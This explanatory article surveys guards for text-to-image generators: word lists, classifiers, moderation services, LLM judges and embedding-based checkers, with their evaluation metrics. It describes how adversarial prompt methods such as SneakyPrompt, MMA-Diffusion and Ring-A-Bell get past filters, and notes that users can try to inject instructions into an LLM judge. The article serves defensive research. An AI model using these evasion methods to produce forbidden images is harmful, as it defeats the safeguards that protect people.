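# Guard models and moderation layers for text-to-image generation as defences against adversarial prompts

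## The image generator, the checks around it and adversarial prompts

A text-to-image generator is a machine-learning system that turns a written description, called the prompt, into a picture. Two well-known examples are Stable Diffusion, whose files anyone can download, and Midjourney, which runs as an online service. Companies that offer these systems generally want to refuse some requests, such as those for sexual images, gore or pictures that harass someone. *SafeGuider* (Qi, Tang and colleagues, 2025) reports that the Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that tracks child abuse imagery, found more than 20,000 inappropriate AI-generated images on dark-web forums, over 3,000 of them showing child abuse.

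A common response is to put separate checks, called external guards, around the generator without changing its weights (the learned numbers that determine what it draws). A prompt checker decides from the prompt, or from the generator's encoding of it, whether to generate an image. An image checker inspects the finished image and decides whether the user receives it. Some companies build their own guards. Others send the text or image to a moderation service, a commercial interface that returns a harm score. OpenAI, Microsoft, Amazon and Google each offer one.

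### One prompt through the pipeline

Suppose a user types "a lighthouse at dusk, in watercolour". The prompt first goes to a checker, which might be a list of forbidden words, a small trained classifier or a large language model. Whichever it is, the checker either passes or blocks the prompt, and it passes this one.

Next the text encoder converts the prompt into numbers. In Stable Diffusion 1.4, a 2022 model that much of this research still tests, the encoder is CLIP, which OpenAI trained to match pictures with captions. The encoder splits the prompt into tokens (words or pieces of words), adds a marker at the start and another at the end, pads the sequence to 77 positions, and outputs 768 numbers for each position. This 77-by-768 table is the prompt embedding. An important row is the end-of-sequence embedding, the vector at the closing marker, which in CLIP encoders summarises the whole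 prompt. Other generators use other encoders. Flux.1, a more recent model, uses both CLIP and a language model named T5-XXL.

From this step on, the generator works only from the embedding, not from the user's words, and this is where most of the trouble with adversarial prompts starts.

The picture itself comes out of a process known as diffusion. The generator starts from random noise and removes it a little at a time. At each step a neural network predicts which part of the current state is noise, once with the prompt embedding and once with an empty prompt, and the system combines the two predictions. In the notation of Yang, Gao and colleagues, in *GuardT2I* (2024), slightly simplified:

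ε̂ = ε(z, ∅) + g · (ε(z, e) − ε(z, ∅))

Here z is the current noisy state, e is the prompt embedding, ∅ is the empty prompt and g is the guidance scale, typically 7.5. The bracketed term is the difference the prompt makes to the prediction. Multiplying it by 7.5 pushes the picture much harder towards a lighthouse than the plain prediction would. Yang and colleagues ran 50 such steps, then used a decoder to turn the result into a 512 by 512 pixel image.

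The image checker runs last. Stable Diffusion ships with one called Safety Checker, which replaces any picture it flags with a black rectangle. The lighthouse picture passes this check too, so the user gets the watercolour.

A prompt checker can save computing time by stopping a bad request before image generation starts. An image checker can only run after generation, which takes much longer than the check. When Yang and colleagues timed Stable Diffusion 1.5 on a data-centre graphics card, generation took about 17.8 seconds and the image checker, Safety Checker, took about 0.13 seconds.

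### The pipeline as a formula

Jin, Weng and colleagues, in *JailbreakDiffBench* (2025), a benchmark of attacks and checkers, describe the whole system with three functions. The prompt checker Cp gives 1 if it lets a prompt p through and 0 if it blocks it. The generator D turns p into an image D(p). The image checker Ci gives 1 if it lets an image through and 0 otherwise. The system's overall answer is then:

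C(p) = 1 if Cp(p) = 1 and Ci(D(p)) = 1; otherwise C(p) = 0

The user receives an image only if both checkers pass it. The benchmark's ideal system has C(p) = 0 for every prompt that requests prohibited content. A system that blocked everything would also meet this condition, so a good test has to include harmless prompts as well.

The formula also implies that an extra check can only remove images from the set that users receive, and it cannot remove only the harmful ones. OpenAI (2025) measured both effects for the image generator in its GPT-4o model by replaying thousands of conversations in which outside testers had tried to get round its safeguards. With checks that could block the prompt or the output, 4.5% of the results in its safety measure violated its policies, and the system wrongly refused 5.9% of the requests that policy allowed. When the chat model could also refuse requests,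 violations fell to 2.9% and wrongful refusals rose to 14.4%.

Real services do not always match the diagram exactly. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT‑4o System Card* (2025) describes a generator embedded in the chat model that produces images piece by piece (autoregressively), whereas the earlier DALL·E 3 used diffusion. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card* (2026) lists a check by a language model before the request reaches the image generator, a second check on all text and images that enter the generator, and a third on the output. One model, trained to reason about policy, performs the last two checks. The formula still fits, since D can be any generator and Cp can stand for two prompt checks in a row. However, a guard that needs a particular kind of prompt embedding will not automatically work with a different generator.

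### Guards and concept erasure

The main alternative to a guard is concept erasure, which changes the generator so that it can no longer draw a given kind of content. Yang and colleagues argue that online services seldom use it because it only removes content that has a clear definition or enough example images, and because it degrades ordinary pictures. A guard leaves the generator unchanged, so it does not alter the pictures it lets through. It is unclear how large this advantage is. In Yang and colleagues' own quality comparison, the erasure method ESD (Erased Stable Diffusion) scored 49.24 on a standard measure of image fidelity where lower is better, against 52.10 for their guard, and the two were level on how well pictures matched their prompts. Two settings of Safe Latent Diffusion, which steers the drawing process away from unsafe content without retraining, did somewhat worse, at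 54.15 and 56.44. The stronger reason to favour guards is probably that a company can update one overnight, by adding a word to a list or swapping in a better classifier, and can put the same guard in front of next year's generator. *DiSCO* (2026), which proposes a defence that works on the prompt, makes the related point that methods that depend on a generator's internals carry over poorly from one architecture to another. Presumably some of that also applies to guards that read the prompt embedding. The drawback of keeping the guard separate from the generator is that someone who runs a downloaded model can leave the guard out.

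### Adversarial prompts

An adversarial prompt is one that a person has written, or a program has computed, to produce a forbidden image while appearing acceptable to the guard. Such prompts can exist because the guard may judge the prompt's text while the generator works from its embedding, and two prompts with completely different wording can have embeddings that lead to much the same picture. Yang and colleagues built their guard on the observation that a prompt a person would call innocent or nonsensical can carry, inside the generator, the meaning of an explicit one.

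Qi and colleagues sort these attacks into two families. One of them, vocabulary substitution, replaces explicit words with indirect, readable ones, such as euphemisms or phrases that only imply the forbidden content. The new wording contains few of the cues that a classifier learned from openly explicit text, but the text encoder still associates it with the forbidden content.

Symbol injection adds computed tokens, often meaningless to a human reader, that shift the prompt embedding towards a forbidden concept. The attack exploits the encoder, which assigns a definite meaning even to strings that no person would write. However, a guard may reject these prompts because they look odd. Readable substitutions don't look odd, so in that respect they seem harder to screen out.

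The two families overlap. Jin and colleagues test one set of computed prompts in two versions, and the second, with all non-dictionary words removed, falls between the families. *DiSCO* describes newer attacks in which a language model writes fluent additions to a prompt. These additions are computed, as in symbol injection, but readable, as in vocabulary substitution.

Researchers also divide attacks by the attacker's access to the target model. A white-box attack uses the model's internals, and a black-box attack does not. Sources sometimes disagree on how to classify an attack. Jin and colleagues class Ring-A-Bell, one of the attacks below, as white-box, while *DiSCO* lists it as black-box.

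Five sets of test prompts come up again and again in this literature:

- I2P (Inappropriate Image Prompts) is a collection of about 4,700 prompts by real users, which Qi and colleagues count as vocabulary substitution. It comes from *Safe Latent Diffusion* (2022), by Patrick Schramowski and colleagues, who searched the prompt-sharing site lexica.art by keyword for hate, harassment, violence, self-harm, sexual content, shocking content and illegal activity.
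- SneakyPrompt uses reinforcement learning, a form of guided trial and error, to find replacements for the words that a filter catches. Its prompts are sexual, and they too count as vocabulary substitution.
- MMA-Diffusion computes prompts that keep the meaning of an explicit request and drop its sensitive words. This is symbol injection, again with sexual content.
- Ring-A-Bell extracts a numerical representation of a concept and looks for prompts that carry it. It is symbol injection, and covers sexual content and violence.
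- P4D (Prompting4Debugging) uses an unprotected generator to find prompts that defeat a protected one, by symbol injection and with sexual content.

Adversarial prompt sets differ in what they were designed to attack, which affects how much a guard's score on each set is worth. SneakyPrompt was designed to get past filters, and so was MMA-Diffusion, which *ForceForget* (2026), a paper on concept erasure, describes as an attack on both prompt filters and image checkers. *ForceForget* describes P4D and Ring-A-Bell as tools for probing generators that have safety mechanisms. A prompt checker that catches prompts from these two tools is therefore catching prompts that were mostly not designed to fool a prompt checker.

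I2P differs from the other prompt sets in that, according to *Distilling Adversarial Prompts from Safety Benchmarks* (2023), users wrote its prompts for a Stable Diffusion service with no input filter and so had no reason to disguise them. A list of 800 words banned by Midjourney would have blocked about 34% of the prompts. I2P is better understood as a sample of prompts likely to produce inappropriate images. Only some of these prompts are adversarial, and human annotators have since judged many prompts in the set harmless.

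All five are also fixed lists, so they test a guard only against old prompts. A determined attacker would study the guard first. An attack designed with knowledge of the guard is called an adaptive attack, and it is a much harder test.

### Measuring a guard

Most guards produce a score, and the operator picks a threshold above which the guard blocks. For example, a hypothetical guard might give every prompt one of five scores and be tested on 100 harmful and 100 harmless prompts.

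| Score | Harmful prompts with this score | Harmless prompts with this score | True positive rate if the guard blocks from here up | False positive rate if the guard blocks from here up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 60 | 2 | 60% | 2% |
| 0.7 | 20 | 3 | 80% | 5% |
| 0.5 | 15 | 15 | 95% | 20% |
| 0.3 | 4 | 30 | 99% | 50% |
| 0.1 | 1 | 50 | 100% | 100% |

The true positive rate is the share of harmful items that the guard flags, and the false positive rate is the share of harmless items that it flags. With the threshold at 0.7, the guard blocks 60 + 20 = 80 harmful prompts and 2 + 3 = 5 harmless ones, so the rates are 80% and 5%. Lowering the threshold to 0.5 raises them to 95% and 20% without making the guard itself better or worse.

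AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the probability that the guard scores a random harmful item above a random harmless one. The test above has 100 × 100 = 10,000 such pairs. The harmful prompt has the higher score in 9,180 of them, and the two are tied in 575. Counting each tie as half gives 9,467.5 out of 10,000, or an AUROC of about 0.947. A guard that scored at random would get 0.5, and a perfect one would get 1. AUROC doesn't depend on the threshold, so it stays at 0.947 whether the company blocks at 0.9 or at 0.3.

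AUROC is therefore a good measure of how well a guard can tell harmful prompts from harmless ones, but it is a poor guide to what a customer will experience. With the threshold at 0.9, the invented guard misses 40 of every 100 harmful prompts, so one paper could truthfully report an AUROC of 0.947 for it while another reports a 40% failure rate.

A compromise is to fix one rate and report the other. The false positive rate at 95% true positive rate is the share of harmless prompts a guard blocks when its threshold is set just low enough to catch 95% of harmful ones. In the table it is 20%. Yang and colleagues argue that this number matters most to commercial services, where frequent false alarms are unacceptable. A simple calculation supports them. Suppose a service receives a million prompts, of which 1% are harmful. At the 0.7 threshold, the guard flags 8,000 of the 10,000 harmful prompts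 and 49,500 of the 990,000 harmless ones, so about six in seven flagged prompts are harmless.

All measures that involve false positives depend on which harmless prompts the tester chose. I2P has no harmless control group, so *Latent Guard* (2024), which presents a prompt checker, adds harmless captions from COCO, a collection of everyday photographs, before computing AUROC. Qi and colleagues also use photo captions as harmless prompts, while Jin and colleagues use 10,000 prompts that people had typed into an image generator. Captions of everyday scenes are probably easier to recognise as harmless than real requests, some of which mention blood or bare skin for innocent reasons, so a guard's false positive rate may be lower on captions than in real use.

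Bypass rate and attack success rate are the measures that cause the most confusion. The bypass rate is the share of adversarial prompts that get past a guard, whether or not a harmful image results. If the 100 harmful prompts in the example are adversarial and the threshold is 0.7, 20 get past and the bypass rate is 20%. If the generator then produces harmful images for 8 of those 20 and an image checker catches 3, 5 harmful images reach the user.

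The attack success rate is the share of attacks that succeed, but papers define success differently. For guards, Qi and colleagues count every prompt that gets past the filter, which gives 20% here. In their adaptive tests, Yang and colleagues multiply the bypass rate by the share of bypassing prompts that produce an unsafe image, which gives 20% × 40% = 8%. Jin and colleagues count only harmful images that pass every check, which gives 5%. Their formal definition of a successful attack also requires the image to match what the attacker originally wanted.

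Jin and colleagues tested DACA, an attack that uses a language model to rewrite the request, against a pipeline with both a prompt checker and an image checker. With Stable Diffusion 1.5 as the generator, 57% of DACA's prompts got past both checkers, but only 8.25% got past both and produced a harmful image. The other prompts that got past had mostly lost the forbidden content along with the wording that would have triggered the guard.

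The definition can even change within a single table. Qi and colleagues count bypassed filters when they test guards but unsafe images when they test concept erasure, because a generator with erased concepts has no filter to bypass. With the invented figures, a guard would score 20% and an erasure method that produced the same 8 harmful images would score 8%, so such comparisons are biased against guards.

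Any measure based on the generated pictures also requires a way to decide which ones are harmful. Qi and colleagues use two automatic classifiers, NudeNet for nudity and Q16 for other harms, while Yang and colleagues use the detector built into Stable Diffusion. Jin and colleagues use GPT-4o and have people check its labels. The number of pictures per prompt also varies, from three in the erasure tests of Qi and colleagues to four in *GuardT2I* and five in *Patronus* (2025), a paper on defending generators against attackers with access to the weights. If one harmful picture is enough for an attack to succeed, and each picture has an independent 20% chance of being harmful, the success rate is 20% with one picture and about 67% with five.

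## Prompt checkers that read the words

The simplest prompt checkers look only at the text of the prompt. The four main designs are word lists, small trained classifiers, commercial moderation services, and large language models that apply a written policy. Jin and colleagues tested examples of all four on the same collection of 10,000 harmless prompts, 3,750 ordinary harmful prompts in nine categories (from gore to copyright infringement), and 2,000 adversarial prompts from MMA-Diffusion. Their overall true positive rates appear to pool the two harmful groups, since most of their accuracy figures are consistent only with pooled rates.

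The harmless prompts come from DiffusionDB, a large collection of prompts written by Stable Diffusion users. Jin and colleagues write in the benchmark's supplement that they chose the most benign prompts in the collection, so the test may understate false positive rates, as tests that use photo captions can.

### Word lists

A keyword filter compares each word of the prompt with a list of forbidden terms and blocks the prompt if it finds a match. It needs no training, a check takes about a millisecond, and the operator can see which word caused a refusal. The keyword filter in the benchmark, NSFW-Word-Matcher (NSFW stands for "not safe for work"), flagged 15.6% of the harmful prompts and 1.6% of the harmless ones. Jin and colleagues describe it as prone to both false positives and misses, but their results support only the claim about misses.

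Matching words against a blocklist ignores context. *DiffGuard* (El Khader, Al Bouzidi et al., 2024) repeats a suggestion that Midjourney blocks words such as "blood" and "breast". A list containing those words would block prompts for a blood orange or a robin's red breast, but removing them would let through some of the images the list is meant to stop. Even a longer list would miss a harmful scene described entirely in ordinary words.

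Word lists are still useful for quickly blocking new slang or a person's name. Microsoft's *What is Azure AI Content Safety?* describes blocklists available alongside the company's trained models, some supplied by Microsoft to catch profanity and others uploaded by the customer. Microsoft's *Azure AI Content Safety Frequently Asked Questions* contradicts part of this, stating that the service has custom lists but no built-in one.

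### Small text classifiers

A text classifier learns from labelled examples. Many small classifiers are derived from BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018. Like the text encoder, the classifier turns each token into a vector of numbers. Several layers then adjust each vector based on the others, so "shot" gets different numbers in "a shot of espresso" and "a soldier shot in the leg". A final layer takes the vector of a special token added to the start of the prompt and turns it into a probability that the prompt is harmful.

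DiffGuard, a well-documented example, was trained by El Khader and colleagues in three sizes, from 67 million to 125 million parameters. The largest took under an hour and a half to train. Public collections of harmful prompts are scarce, so the team assembled about 240,000 texts from six sources. The harmless texts include image captions and machine-written prompts for DALL·E. The harmful texts include scene descriptions from IMDb's parental guides, captions of explicit web images, and titles of gore videos. Wikipedia comments, which human raters had labelled for toxicity, include both kinds.

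Training adjusts the model to reduce a weighted error:

L = −Σ [ w₀ · (1 − y) · log(1 − ŷ) + w₁ · y · log(ŷ) ]

Here y is 1 for a harmful text and 0 for a harmless one, and ŷ is the model's estimated probability of harm. Each weight is 1 minus the share of its class in the data. About 60% of the texts are harmless, so w₀ is 0.4 and w₁ is 0.6, which keeps the larger class from dominating the error. A harmful text that the model scores at 0.9 adds 0.6 × 0.105 ≈ 0.06 to the error, while one scored at 0.1 adds 0.6 × 2.303 ≈ 1.38. El Khader and colleagues also tuned the models towards a measure that weights missed harmful prompts at 0.7 and false alarms at 0.3.

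None of the harmful training texts is a prompt that someone typed into an image generator. This may matter, because a model can lower its error by learning what film guides or web comments look like on the page. An experiment by El Khader and colleagues hints at this problem. They tested models trained on raw text on prompts as written, then on the same prompts with capitals, punctuation, numbers and web addresses removed. One test set combined 200 sexual prompts from SneakyPrompt with 400 harmless sentences written by the language model Llama 3. The other, the Unsafe dataset, mixes posts from the forum 4chan, prompts from lexica.art and ordinary photo captions.

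| Model and test set | Harmless prompts flagged, raw text | Harmless prompts flagged, cleaned text | Harmful prompts missed, raw text | Harmful prompts missed, cleaned text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small, SneakyPrompt set | 45.4% | 2.2% | 2.1% | 7.0% |
| Medium, SneakyPrompt set | 52.2% | 0.0% | 2.1% | 20.1% |
| Small, Unsafe dataset | 29.7% | 10.1% | 3.2% | 3.0% |
| Medium, Unsafe dataset | 24.5% | 4.5% | 3.2% | 6.1% |

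The cleaning step barely changed the words, yet the small model's false positive rate on the SneakyPrompt set fell from 45.4% to 2.2%. A plausible explanation is that the classifier had partly learned to treat the punctuation of ordinary prose as a sign of harm. An operator who installed the model without the cleaning step would get far more false positives on similar prompts.

A classifier that is probably a version of the small model did worse in an outside test by Jin and colleagues, who took it from the online account of Elias Al Bouzidi, *DiffGuard*'s second author. It flagged 63.5% of the harmful prompts and 2.2% of the harmless ones. In El Khader and colleagues' own tests, the small model always flagged at least 91.9% of the harmful prompts. Part of the gap arises because the outside benchmark also counts copyright infringement and disinformation as harmful, and DiffGuard's training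 data has no such categories. A fine-tuned classifier can only recognise the kinds of harm that its labels covered, and extending it takes new examples and more training.

Another small classifier, NSFW-Text-Classifier, is also descended from BERT. It flagged 83.5% of the harmful prompts in the benchmark and 14.6% of the harmless ones, taking about 18 milliseconds per prompt. Detoxify, an open classifier that the company Unitary trained on online comments, gives separate scores for categories such as insults, threats and obscenity.

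### Commercial text moderation services

A commercial service is usually a trained classifier too, but the provider runs it and can change it without the customer's involvement. It returns a separate score or severity level for each category of harm, and the customer decides what to do with the result.

OpenAI's current service, omni-moderation, has 13 categories, including hate, harassment, self-harm, sexual content, violence and illicit activity, some with subcategories such as graphic violence. It returns a yes-or-no flag and a score between 0 and 1 for each category, plus an overall flag. The score is the model's confidence that the text belongs in the category, so a mildly violent sentence can score higher than a horrifying one if it is a clearer case. OpenAI advises customers to treat the scores as signals for their own policy. It also warns that it plans to keep upgrading the model,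 so thresholds that customers have set may need recalibrating.

In Jin and colleagues' test, omni-moderation flagged only 43.8% of the harmful prompts and 0.14% of the harmless ones. Its AUROC was 0.933, the highest of all the text checkers, so its scores separated harmful from harmless prompts quite well, and most of the misses were due to the threshold for flagging. A customer who ignored the flag and set lower thresholds on the scores could presumably have caught far more harmful prompts, but with more false alarms. Prompts involving copyright or disinformation may still get low scores even when the service works as intended, because OpenAI has no category for either.

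The older of Microsoft's two services, Azure Content Moderator, gives three category scores between 0 and 1 and a flag that recommends human review. Microsoft's *Learn text moderation concepts* describes the classifier as an English-only model for abusive, derogatory or discriminatory language. The service raises the flag when any score passes an internal threshold, which customers can replace with their own. Jin and colleagues cite this Azure text service, which flagged 32.4% of the harmful prompts and 0.24% of the harmless ones.

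Its replacement, Azure AI Content Safety, sorts text into four categories: hate, sexual content, violence and self-harm. It rates the severity of the text in each category as safe, low, medium or high, rather than giving a confidence score. Microsoft has trained and tested the text models in eight languages. By default, the service filters text of medium severity or higher. Customers can change this threshold, but the documentation's table of settings confusingly labels blocking from low severity upwards as the "least restrictive" option, although it blocks the most.

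Text moderation in Google's Cloud Natural Language service and toxicity detection in Amazon Comprehend also return a confidence score for each of several categories. Google's service flagged prompts much more readily than the other two in the benchmark, including 75.9% of harmful prompts and 9.6% of harmless ones.

### Why image prompts differ from chat messages

Any harm in an image prompt lies in the picture it describes, whereas a threat or a racist insult is harmful as text. The prompt "A battlefield after the fighting, close up, photorealistic" contains no insults, threats or dangerous advice and would be unremarkable in a chat about history, but the image could be full of mutilated bodies.

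Providers' category definitions can cause a text checker to misjudge image prompts. OpenAI's "illicit" category covers text that gives advice or instructions on committing illicit acts. A request for a picture of a drug laboratory gives no advice, so it may fall outside the category even if the operator forbids such pictures. The violence category fits image prompts better because it covers content that depicts violence or injury.

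Microsoft's severity scales are a clearer case, since the company publishes one for text and another for images. The text scale rates sex scenes in fictional and artistic contexts low, while the image scale rates "sex in artwork" high. With the default threshold at medium, a prompt asking for such an artwork could pass the text check even though the image scale would rate the resulting picture high. Similarly, the text scale gives a low rating to violent or graphic scenes in fiction, games and art that do not glorify violence, while the image scale rates explicit gore high. Both scales make sense for their own purpose, but problems arise when a company uses the text scale to screen prompts for an image generator.

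A classifier trained on abusive comments may also wrongly flag rude words in a prompt for an innocent picture, such as a cartoon of a man calling his toaster stupid.

Providers' published tests give little evidence that their models check image prompts well. OpenAI's *Omni-moderation-2024-09-26 Information for developers* (2026) lists test data that includes tweets, posts from a white supremacist forum, Reddit comments, a collection of toxic comments and a set of OpenAI's own. The reported area under the precision-recall curve, which is high when a model finds most harmful items without flagging many harmless ones, ranges across categories from 0.637 for threatening harassment to 0.950 for sexual content. The model could do better or worse on scene descriptions than on this ordinary text. OpenAI also trains it on de-identified data from real use, which may include some image requests.

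It is unclear how much of the weak performance on image prompts comes from this mismatch. In Jin and colleagues' test, a classifier labelled as being for Stable Diffusion prompts flagged only 40.7% of the harmful ones, far fewer than Google's general-purpose service. The classifier did much better on sexual prompts than on most other kinds, so covering too few kinds of harm was probably a bigger problem than the wrong style of text. A clean test would train one copy of a classifier on comments and another on image prompts, using the same harm categories, and compare the two.

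### Language models with a written policy

With a large language model, the operator can state the rule in words. The model receives the policy and the user's prompt and generates a verdict. In principle this solves the problem of scenes, since the operator can write the policy in terms of what the picture would show.

El Khader and colleagues tried an early, small-scale version of the idea with a model of about 180 million parameters that judges whether one statement follows from another. Without any training on harmful prompts, the model estimates whether a prompt is about a given topic. On the SneakyPrompt set, it detected 96% of the harmful prompts at a threshold of 0.95 and 98% at 0.8. Operators can change the topics at any time, but a topic defines what to block much less precisely than a policy does.

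Jin and colleagues gave GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini a policy with nine categories, each defined in one sentence. They told the models to judge whether the prompt contained or requested anything in those categories and to reply with only SAFE or UNSAFE. GPT-4o flagged 90.8% of the harmful prompts, the highest rate of any checker, but it also flagged 54.8% of the harmless ones.

The policy's breadth is probably part of the reason. Its political category covers any reference to political figures or famous people, and its copyright category covers famous characters and brand logos. Users often ask image generators for such things, and a model that applied the definitions literally would refuse a friendly portrait of a film star. Some of GPT-4o's apparent errors may therefore be correct applications of the policy.

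Jin and colleagues then added example prompts under the category definitions. The results changed considerably:

| Judge | True positive rate, policy only | True positive rate, with examples | False positive rate, policy only | False positive rate, with examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 90.8% | 86.7% | 54.8% | 28.7% |
| GPT-4o mini | 84.0% | 76.6% | 13.8% | 6.7% |

With the examples, GPT-4o refused about 2,610 fewer harmless prompts in this collection but missed about 240 more harmful ones. The trade-off was worse for GPT-4o mini, which refused about 710 fewer harmless prompts and missed about 425 more harmful ones. The examples probably narrowed the policy's broad definitions, so that a model shown what the policy means by shocking content no longer refused everything a little gloomy. Even with the examples, GPT-4o refused more than a quarter of the harmless prompts, which few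 public services could tolerate.

Because the judge gives one-word answers, the operator also has no score to set a threshold on, and can make the judge stricter or more lenient only by changing the policy's wording or the choice of examples. The benchmark lists an AUROC for each judge, but this is just the average of the true positive rate and the share of harmless prompts let through. For GPT-4o without examples, that is (0.908 + 0.452) / 2 = 0.680. This figure describes a single setting, so comparing it with the AUROC of a checker that gives graded scores puts the judge at a disadvantage. Adding examples raised the average to 0.790 for GPT-4o, which became better at telling harmful prompts from harmless ones. The average for GPT-4o mini stayed at about 0.85, because the examples mostly made it more lenient.

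Llama Guard is a family of language models that Meta trained to judge chat messages against a list of hazards. In Jin and colleagues' test, Llama Guard 3 flagged nothing. This result is doubtful, because the collection includes openly explicit prompts and an AUROC of 0.661 suggests that the model's scores partly separated harmful prompts from harmless ones. The reported accuracy of 68.1% doesn't fit either, since a checker that passed every prompt in the full collection would be right 63.5% of the time. A fault in the set-up, such as in how the test read the model's output, seems at least as likely as the model failing to recognise any harmful prompt. The model was also slow, taking about 1.4 seconds per prompt.

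Newer open models take the policy as an explicit input. Artificial Analysis' *Benchmarking guardrail models for safety, refusal, and latency*, made with NVIDIA, tested several of them. OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard takes a whole policy as its instructions and reasons about the message before answering. IBM's Granite Guardian 4.1 takes a criterion and answers yes or no, optionally writing out its reasoning first. Google's ShieldGemma takes a guideline. The benchmark ran other models, including Llama Guard 4 and Qwen3Guard, with their built-in templates.

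The policy that Artificial Analysis wrote for gpt-oss-safeguard would need rewriting for an image service. It separates requests for harmful content and harmful depictions from "benign mentions", a class that includes fiction. One of its examples of a safe request is writing a romantic scene between consenting adults, which an operator that bans sexual images would want marked unsafe. All 7,232 test prompts were text for chatbots, so the comparison doesn't show how well these models would apply a policy about images.

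The policy also forbids the model from following instructions inside the message under review. The model receives both the policy and the user's prompt as text, so a user can try to give it instructions through the prompt. This would be pointless with a word list, which cannot follow instructions.

### Versions tested and versions in service

Published results often concern products that have since changed. OpenAI's *Deprecations* and similar notices from Microsoft show what has become of the main ones.

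| Checker | Status in late 2026 | Successor |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI text-moderation | OpenAI shut it down on 27 October 2025 | omni-moderation |
| OpenAI omni-moderation | In service; OpenAI directs customers to omni-moderation-latest | None announced |
| Azure Content Moderator | Deprecated since February 2024; Microsoft plans to retire it on 15 March 2027 | Azure AI Content Safety |
| GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini | Deprecated; OpenAI plans to shut them down on 14 January 2027 | GPT-6 Luna |
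| Llama Guard 3 | Artificial Analysis still included it in its comparison | Llama Guard 4 |

Jin and colleagues' Azure figures are for Content Moderator, which Microsoft had already deprecated when the benchmark appeared, so they can't be used to judge Content Safety. Tests of OpenAI's service from before September 2024 must have used an older model, because the first omni-moderation version dates from that month. Results for omni-moderation can also become outdated, since OpenAI can replace the model behind omni-moderation-latest without changing the name.

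## Prompt checkers that read the generator's own encoding

An adversarial prompt can be worded harmlessly, but it only works if its embedding still encodes the forbidden content in some form. A prompt checker can therefore classify the embedding instead of the text. The text encoder has to run anyway, so this adds little computation. The operator needs access to the encoder's output, which customers of a closed image service don't have.

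### SafeGuider's recogniser

Qi and colleagues' guard, SafeGuider, classifies only the embedding row at the closing marker. In CLIP's text encoder, each position can draw only on earlier positions, so the closing marker is the first that can draw on the whole prompt. Qi and colleagues checked this on photo captions and P4D attacks, and in every prompt the closing marker drew on the other tokens more than any other position did.

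For Stable Diffusion 1.4, the recogniser works as follows:

1. The text encoder turns the prompt into its usual table of 77 rows and 768 columns.
2. The recogniser takes the 768 numbers in the closing marker's row and ignores the rest.
3. A neural network with three layers shrinks them in stages to two outputs, one for "safe" and one for "unsafe".
4. A softmax function turns the two outputs into probabilities that add up to 1. The probability of "safe" is the safety score.
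5. A prompt that scores above 0.5 goes straight to the generator. SafeGuider treats any other prompt as unsafe and, in its full version, rewrites it instead of refusing it.

The training data came from 9,275 harmless captions from Conceptual Captions (a collection of image captions from the web), 8,585 vocabulary substitution prompts from a collection called META, and 2,000 symbol injection prompts from MMA-Diffusion. Qi and colleagues trained on about 80% of these and kept the rest for testing. Training minimises this loss:

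L = −(1/N₁) Σ log(p) − (1/N₀) Σ log(1 − p)

Here p is the safety score. The first sum runs over the N₁ harmless prompts and the second over the N₀ adversarial ones. Averaging the groups separately gives them equal weight, although the adversarial group is slightly larger. This is ordinary cross-entropy with balanced classes, though Qi and colleagues present it as a custom loss that encourages varied scores. It does not balance the two attack families, even though substitution prompts outnumber injection prompts by more than four to one.

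### The distance between harmless and adversarial prompts

Before training the recogniser, Qi and colleagues measured how far apart the groups lie, using the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD). This measure needs a function k that gives the similarity of two embeddings. For two groups of embeddings, x and y:

MMD² = average k(x, x′) + average k(y, y′) − 2 · average k(x, y)

The first two terms are the average similarities within each group, and the third subtracts twice the average similarity between the groups. If the average similarity is 0.8 within each group and 0.3 between them, MMD² is 0.8 + 0.8 − 0.6 = 1.0. If the average between the groups is also 0.8, MMD² is 0.

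The MMD between harmless prompts and symbol-injection prompts was 0.993, compared with 0.496 for vocabulary substitution. Substitution prompts therefore look more like harmless ones to the recogniser and should be harder to catch. They aren't necessarily twice as hard to catch, because the scale of MMD depends on k, which Qi and colleagues don't specify. MMD also compares whole groups, so a few attacks can closely resemble harmless prompts even when the value is high.

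The recogniser's errors mostly follow this pattern. The table gives the share of adversarial prompts that it let through.

| Test set | Attack family | Source used in training? | Missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| META, sexual | Substitution | Yes | 2.05% |
| META, other harms | Substitution | Yes | 1.34% |
| MMA-Diffusion | Injection | Yes | 1.12% |
| I2P, sexual | Substitution | No | 5.48% |
| I2P, other harms | Substitution | No | 1.40% |
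| SneakyPrompt | Substitution | No | 2.78% |
| P4D | Injection | No | 0.46% |
| Ring-A-Bell, sexual | Injection | No | 0.01% |
| Ring-A-Bell, other harms | Injection | No | 0.01% |

The lowest figure, 0.01%, probably stands for zero, since measuring a rate that low would require thousands of test prompts. In a later test on the sexual Ring-A-Bell prompts, Qi and colleagues report a rate of 0.41%, which is consistent with one miss in about 240 prompts.

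The false positive rate was 0.70% on Conceptual Captions and 0.15% on COCO captions, which the recogniser had not seen in training. Both rates are very good, but they come from tests on photo captions.

### Latent Guard and its changeable list

Blocking a new kind of content with SafeGuider requires retraining the recogniser. *Latent Guard* keeps the main advantage of a word list, that the operator can edit it at any time, but compares meanings instead of spellings.

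Its training data, CoPro, covers 723 harmful concepts. A language model wrote prompts around each concept, then edited each prompt to remove the concept and leave the rest unchanged. In the paper's example, a man who gets murdered becomes a man who gets kissed. Including the synonym and adversarial versions, CoPro has 226,104 prompts.

The guard adds a small trained layer on top of the frozen CLIP encoder. The layer uses cross-attention, which works out how relevant each token of the prompt is to the concept under test:

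A = softmax(QKᵀ / √d)

Q comes from the concept, K comes from the prompt, and d is the length of the vectors. For the concept "murder", the token "murdered" should get a high weight and "man" a low one. The layer uses these weights to combine the prompt's tokens into a single vector, so the same prompt gets a different vector for each concept on the list. Each concept also has its own vector, which training pulls towards prompts that contain the concept and pushes away from the edited safe versions and from prompts about other concepts.

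When a user submits a prompt, the guard computes the cosine distance (a measure of the angle between two vectors) between each concept's vector and the prompt's vector for that concept. If any distance is below a threshold, the guard blocks the prompt. Checking 578 concepts added about a millisecond to the normal text encoding.

The paper compares Latent Guard with a word list containing the same concepts and with a 7-billion-parameter language model that judged prompts without a list. The test sets mix harmful and harmless prompts, and the table gives the share of prompts each checker classified correctly.

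| Harmful prompts in the test | Word list | Language model | Latent Guard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training concepts, named openly | 80.5% | 74.7% | 86.8% |
| Training concepts, as synonyms | 54.9% | 76.4% | 82.8% |
| Training concepts, adversarial | 58.7% | 86.7% | 82.9% |
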